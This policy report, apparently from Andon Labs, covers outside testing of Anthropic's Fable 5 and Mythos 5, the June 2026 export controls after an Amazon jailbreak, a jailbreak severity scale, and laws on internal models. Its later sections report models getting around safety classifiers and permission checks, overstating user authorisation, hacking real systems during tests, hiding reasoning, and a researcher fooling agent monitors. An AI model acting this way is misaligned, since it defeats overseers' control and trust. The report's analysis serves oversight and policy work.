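| Andon Labs | Fable 5 | Behaviour in a simulated business |

Unlike customers, the institute also had access to the probabilities that the model assigns to certain tokens. It used them to make its test scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. Even so, Mythos 5 could tell real conversations from the institute's imitations 84% of the time when asked to compare them.

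Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. The institute found Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks without being detected, while Anthropic found it worse. Anthropic thinks differences in the tasks and monitors most likely explain this. The institute also tested a pre-release version, which makes the conflict harder to resolve.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and METR said it would need more time, tests and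 information to be more confident.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create the benchmark of known attacks that Gray Swan ran on Fable 5.1. That contribution didn't require access to an unreleased model. Anthropic's June system card has no section on testing by the centre, though governments don't always publish such work.

Anthropic further restricted outside access in September, writing that external evaluations "must now be run with our blocking classifiers enabled". It described this as a security requirement for more capable models. The rule makes outside results more relevant to the public product but less useful for measuring what the model can do without the classifiers. Anthropic says some outside testers still receive versions without refusal training, but with the classifiers on, they may not be able to tell whether a model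 failed or a classifier stopped it.

Under this rule, any claim that Anthropic's weights lack a dangerous ability therefore depends more on Anthropic's own tests. The UK institute tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cybersecurity safeguards off, so governments can test models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's concern is legitimate, because someone could steal or misuse each additional unfiltered copy or account.

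An independent researcher with only public access can test whether Fable 5 completes a dangerous task without fallback. If it does, that proves the weights have the ability, so Mythos 5 has it too. The researcher can also find jailbreaks, count false positives, track scores over time and, because the API reports visible fallbacks, record which model answered each request. This work needs no permission from Anthropic beyond an ordinary account, though some security tests could break the company's rules.

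Failures are much harder for this researcher to interpret. On GPQA, Fable 5's own answers earned 55.56%. If the filters had blocked 40% of the questions, the weights might have scored anything from 55.56% to 95.56% without filters. The researcher could narrow that range by assuming the blocked questions were as difficult as the rest, but this may be wrong because filters block questions by subject. Public access also doesn't include a helpful-only version, and hidden weakening of the kind Anthropic abandoned in June might leave no record.

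### Which version to test for each claim

The last column gives the main versions that Anthropic or its outside testers used for the June release.

| Safety claim | Version that must be tested | Version used in June |
|---|---|---|
| The weights lack a dangerous ability | A helpful-only version of the final weights, with filters off and expert help | Mythos 5 with filters off for hacking; partly an earlier helpful-only version for biology |
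| The model refuses harmful requests without help from filters | Mythos 5 with filters off | Mythos 5 with filters off |
| The public can't obtain a dangerous ability | Fable 5 with its current filters, under sustained attack, together with its fallback model | Fable 5 in some tests; Opus 4.8 with similar filters in others |
| The public product behaves well | Fable 5 with fallback on, including jobs that change models partway through | Mainly Mythos 5; about 440 misuse sessions with Fable 5 |
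| The public product resists hidden instructions | Fable 5 with fallback on | Mainly Mythos 5; Anthropic published results with fallback in September |
| Vetted customers can use the model safely | Mythos 5 with the filter settings those customers receive | Mythos 5 with filters off |
| The developer's staff can use the model safely | The version the staff use, with the same tools and permissions | Mythos 5, including earlier versions in use at Anthropic |

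## The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

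### From the launch to the shutdown and back

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It isn't clear how the researchers' findings reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee questioned him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026).

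Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed a letter that reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

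Because the rule restricted access by nationality, it led to a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Blocking connections from abroad would not have excluded foreigners in the US, such as a Canadian working in Chicago. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but mentioned no exemption for Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back. A third letter lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Mythos partners outside the United States.

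### What the Amazon report showed

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from people who took a side in the dispute. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read it at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

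According to Moussouris, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, but they then found a way to make it identify a number of the flaws. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Moussouris says the researchers had to carry out several steps by hand.

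Neither account mentions a previously unknown flaw, an attack on a real system or a universal jailbreak. Some public descriptions went much further. Citing press reports, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits for them. The descriptions may differ partly because the planted flaws were new to the model, although the researchers knew where they were.

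Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got the same result from a model that was already on sale, or from Kimi without any company monitoring its use.

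This is strong evidence that the reported answers were harmless, but weak evidence about the technique that produced them. A task that every model can do can't show how much more Fable 5 would have done on a hard one. A better test would have been to try the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve, such as the harder exploits in ExploitBench, and see whether the filters still triggered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is true of the results in the report.

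### The arguments for and against the order

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

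That description doesn't fit what Anthropic and Moussouris say about the report, but the government had a better argument, which was that the bypass was a warning. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to Fable's dangerous abilities were about to appear. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress against Fable 5's filters before the launch and had not finished its attack. If a foreign intelligence service got through, fixing the filters later would not take back the exploits it had obtained.

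Kessler told the committee that the government relied on its own assessment of the risk. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, but did not describe what it had found. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and for results from other companies' models. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

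Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, though it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It argued that it had never promised perfect filters, and had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find and to catch the rest through monitoring. It added that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is probably right, since testers have found a way past the safeguards of every leading model they have studied closely.

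Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power earlier that month, with decisions based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. The company objected that this order had not followed such a process.

Many security specialists opposed the controls. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, published an open letter asking the government to lift them. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which defenders do every day.

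The second point is more convincing than the first. Other models matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, but Opus 4.8 did far worse than Mythos 5 when Anthropic had both build attacks on Firefox. A jailbreak that gave users access to that ability would have been serious, and the signatories' case holds only if this one did not.

Moussouris made a more basic objection, that nobody could remove the behaviour in the report without making the model worse at repairing software and checking the repairs. She had seen export rules cause similar trouble before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". These were so broad that they also covered the reports researchers send to companies about flaws in their products. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating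 exemptions.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

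Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. In it, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

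Both grounds assume that a foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives an export. Under American law, an export can happen inside the country. If a California company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law can count that as sending the technology to China. This is called a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of technology or source code.

A Fable user sends questions and gets answers, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, which suggests that House members thought those powers did not already cover it.

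The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that distillation probably isn't a release, by analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

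Rozenshtein describes a theory more favorable to the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be an export even if access to the model is not. Under this theory, the legality of a blanket ban depends partly on whether Fable 5's filters reliably stop such answers. If they do, there is little left to control. If they don't, the government can argue that only a complete ban is safe.

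The letter, however, named the two models rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled items those answers would help to build. It also applied to every foreign national, although the rule on military intelligence covers only certain countries. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter's text, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

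Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which made the suit much less urgent and left companies unsure whether the department can impose such controls again.

### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

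The result partly contradicts Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic could block it, but doing so produced more false positives, the kind of drawback she had predicted. Ordinary programmers bore much of this burden for about two months, until Anthropic relaxed the rules in Fable 5.1, even though the gap it had closed gave attackers nothing new. In a later post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

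CAISI tested the filters from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its order had rested on doubts about the earlier filters.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as summarised by Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said that before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing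 and set aside computing power for joint research.

None of these published terms deals with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out, and Fable 5 went back on sale around the world. The order had restricted who could use the model, but it ended with a change to what the public version would answer.

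### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

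An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. The one exception is a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have, in which case the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. The Amazon bypass scores roughly as follows on these criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Answers that significantly speed up experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right |
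| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Works on the first or second try and needs little skill with AI models | Moderate; the technique was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Ease of discovery | The technique is public or very easy to find | Low while the report was confidential, then the maximum once the press had described the technique |

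Under the first row, the bypass scores CJS-0. The other three rows would count only if an assessor rejected that score. Fortune (2026) reported on Monday 15 June that Moussouris had found the jailbreak easy, and by then its main idea was public. An assessor who saw even a small gain in capability would therefore have graded the bypass higher that day than on Friday 12 June, though neither the model nor the technique had changed.

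The first criterion measures the right thing, but Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the evidence for the score of zero comes from Anthropic's own tests. The scale also grades a jailbreak by what it has been shown to unlock, whereas the officials were worried about what might come next. The draft partly allows for that concern, because an assessor may raise the calculated level, though never lower it, if no fix is likely soon or for other reasons. A government assessor could have raised the grade by citing Moussouris's own argument that the behaviour was unfixable.

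Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could. The same behaviour today would score zero because, as IT Brief New Zealand explains, scanners and existing models can already find it. This makes sense for one old flaw, but every stronger model that a rival releases also lowers the grade of the next jailbreak. The overall danger can therefore grow while each new step looks small, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's argument about marginal risk for gpt-oss.

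The scale also depends on people reporting jailbreaks and someone judging them. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws, and promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to other developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government collect reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month. An assessor outside the company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest in the draft.

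By September, Anthropic was using terms from its scale to report that it knew of no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first. If developers agreed on a scale, their reports would be easier to compare, but a government could still restrict a model whose latest jailbreak had a low grade.

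### Why the less restricted version came back first

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it runs with fewer filters and so can do more. Its protection depends mainly on who uses it, and officials could approve a list of organisations. Fable 5 is open to anyone, so its protection depends on the filters, which took longer to fix and test.

The government targeted Fable 5 because of the underlying model's capabilities that its filters were blocking. It left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the market, although both could produce everything in the Amazon report. Fable 5's weights were the same in July as in June, but Anthropic had added a new classifier and made new promises.

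This exposes a weakness in selling one model in two versions. The fault in the public version's filters made no difference to vetted users, who already had permission for much riskier work, but they lost access to Mythos 5 too. Among them were the organisations Anthropic had chosen to protect critical software, which went without the model for two weeks. A developer that gives the public a separate, weaker model is less likely to disrupt its vetted users in this way.

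Testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic from the export controls either. CEPA, a policy institute, says that the US and UK governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and describes the model as "cleared". Anthropic says only that it worked with both governments to attack the safeguards. Whatever the review concluded, it did not bind the Commerce Department.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on one company. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had already given in to a request. On the day Mythos 5 returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group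 of customers whose names it had shared with the government.

Anthropic turned down a request to pause and lost both products within days, while OpenAI accepted a limited release and avoided an order. Transformer concluded that a company now needs permission to release a frontier model. That overstates the law but fairly describes the incentives.

Anthropic's history with the administration makes it harder to predict how the government would treat another company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The different treatment could reflect a real difference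 in risk or the quarrel with Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which without the government's evaluation.

The settlement did little to reduce the uncertainty. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

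Customers have begun to plan for another interruption. Spencer Fane advises them to cover sudden government shutdowns in their contracts and to make sure they can switch to another model. The problem is greater for customers abroad because the order was aimed at them. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the security firm Black Duck says that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on AI services that can disappear from the global market. Some customers may turn to open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely and whose refusals anyone can remove with further training.

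## Stronger models kept inside companies, and the rules that reach them

The June export controls applied to two models that Anthropic was already selling. AI companies also have models that no customer can use in any version, and by the autumn of 2026 some of these were producing major scientific results. Many AI rules take effect only when a company releases a model, so they may not apply to its strongest model.

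### Results from models nobody could buy

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

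In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that on 16 October an internal Claude model found the core of a much faster method for a basic logic problem, with no human input. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December.

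The next day Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

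Anthropic had been more open on 28 July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a shortened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. That explains the secrecy, but the secrecy also leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the unreleased models can do.

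A company may also hold a model back because it behaves badly. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The case shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but not whether OpenAI's staff kept using the shelved model.

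### How large the gap is

The best public figures are for a model Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models it had on 15 July. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff nevertheless used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for tasks such as coding.

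*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai, reports scores on CoBench, a set of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 solved 62.8%, Mythos Preview solved 54.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. If each model tried each problem once, chance alone would typically move the difference between two scores by about 3 points. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is therefore probably real, while the 4.5-point gap between the two Mythos models could be due to chance.

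On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many tests, Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) equates this lead with about a month of progress but suspects that the figure is too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model the general skills that customers want. A model can evidently be slightly ahead overall and much further ahead at the company's own research.

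That lead may not have lasted long. On 1 September, 48 days after the date the risk report covers, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and called the model behind them its "latest and most capable". If Anthropic was counting Model 2, the public could by then use a version of a model at least as capable, except on the filtered subjects.

The reports from November describe a much larger gap. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Their accounts don't contradict the August figures, which are for an earlier model. But Mills doesn't name the sources or give scores, and some of the sources wanted the companies to stop training new models, so they had a reason to emphasise the danger.

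The mathematical results are firmer evidence of ability, but they don't measure the gap between internal and public models well. That would require giving the best public model the same problems, computing power and expert help. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from a better model and how much from a larger budget. The cryptography findings are even harder to date because the companies have decided not to publish the "exact discovery timelines".

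A gap in time and a gap in ability are also different things:

gap in ability = pace of progress × time between internal use and release

thezvi estimates that Anthropic's index rises by about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, a model kept inside the company for four months would be about 6 points ahead of the public version. If internal models doubled the pace of research, the gap after four months would be 12 points. The public could therefore fall further behind even if the company waited no longer to release its models.

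### Why internal use has its own risks

Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a report in 2025 on internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. It argued that companies have strong reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, because they can use them to automate AI research, their scarcest resource, while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". It warned in particular that a misaligned model could gain lasting influence over how later models are built, or that a company could gain great power without anyone outside noticing.

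People who work for an AI company often use models with fewer restrictions than customers do, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the chats of about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off. It had also switched off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the fault for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse, although incomplete records would make misuse harder to find.

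Testing creates a similar danger because testers remove safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity filters used in the public versions.

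Anthropic disclosed three of these cases in July after searching about 141,000 test records. That search had missed some records, and the fourth case turned up in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Its safeguards had been removed and its internet access was switched on.

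OpenAI had a more damaging incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The hack didn't depend on anyone outside the company having a jailbreak or an account, so the controls on public and trusted-access versions had no bearing on it.

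#### A model with access to its developer's systems

Employees give internal models access that a customer's copy would never have. A model may edit the company's code, start other AI agents or run jobs on the company's computers. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that during its own use the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

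Usage is high, so even a rate just under 0.01% could mean many cases. If staff and their agents generated 10 million completions a week, there could be almost 1,000, though most would presumably be harmless shortcuts. The rate includes only cases the monitoring caught, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected.

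An experiment at Anthropic shows how much monitoring can depend on written reasoning. A researcher from METR spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort". But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time, which had to write out such plans. This protection weakens as models become able to plan without writing. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

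#### A model that helps build the next one

The August risk report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Several concern later models. The current model could do poor work on safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in code for a successor to use, or corrupt a successor's training data. Such damage would be hard to undo because the company might not discover it until several generations of models had inherited it.

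Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low, up from "very low" in its previous assessment, because the hacking incidents had made the company less certain. thezvi accepts that the risk was low but thinks the analysis focuses too much on models that intend harm. At OpenAI, according to thezvi, most of the harm around the Hugging Face hack was incidental and included corruption of the company's own training process.

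Internal models also speed up AI development. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, well above Model 2's 62.8%. One of the early-warning thresholds in the company's safety policy is AI doubling its overall pace of progress, and it concluded that this had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR's view deserves weight because it saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

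### Whether the rules follow the model, the version or the release

A law can cover a model as soon as a company trains it, cover each version the company makes, or apply only when outsiders get access. The choice matters most for a model like Model 2, which was in heavy use although the company never planned to sell it.

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, so a model can qualify before anyone outside the company has used it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally",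 and how it protects "unreleased model weights".

The public gets less information about an internal model than about a released one. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company makes a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, available to a third party. Both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 meet that test, because vetted partners are third parties too. A model used only by employees doesn't require a report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see these summaries.

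SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5.1 came close to the deception described when it overstated what a user had authorised. Anthropic found that the model was only trying to finish its task, which suggests that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, so the state may never learn of cases the company considers minor.

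New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, which would have brought internal models fully within its rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it much closer to California's law. The final act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

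#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Most of the duties start when a company places a model on the European market. The Act excludes research and development before that point. Its explanatory recitals also say the duties should not apply to a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

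The Act covers much more once a model is on the market. The developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Under Commission guidelines, everything the developer later builds from the same large pretraining run counts as part of the same model. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any helpful-only version made from the same run are therefore one model under European law.

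The law could therefore treat two equally capable internal models at the same company differently, depending on how they were trained. If Model 2 came from the same pretraining run as Mythos 5, the duties for the released model would cover it even though no customer could use it. If Anthropic trained Model 2 from scratch, those duties might not cover it until it was released.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that follows it must update its report on a model if a change to the model materially undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The company may do less testing on a separate model, such as a smaller one in the same family, if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has fully assessed. This requires that the company foresees no materially different dangers, that the new model scores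 no higher on relevant quick tests, and that no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, materially raises the risk.

These conditions favour assessing the least restricted version first. A company that has shown Mythos 5 to be acceptable without filters can easily justify a version with more filters, provided it also checks the fallback model. Showing that a restricted version is acceptable doesn't justify a less restricted one, because lifting a filter or training a model to refuse less removes a safeguard that the earlier conclusion relied on.

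#### Federal commitments in the United States

The voluntary review in the executive order of 2 June 2026 is tied to release, so it does not cover a model with no launch date. The June export controls did apply inside a company, since they also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but they are no longer in force.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, applies mainly to companies rather than to particular models. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. How much the auditors learn about internal models will depend on whether the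 standards require access to those models.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What starts the main duties | A model that only staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training a large enough model; a public report when outsiders get it | Covered by the framework and by private summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
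| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Placing the model on the European market | Generally outside, unless it comes from the same pretraining run as a released model |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, but taking part is voluntary | A planned release | Not covered |
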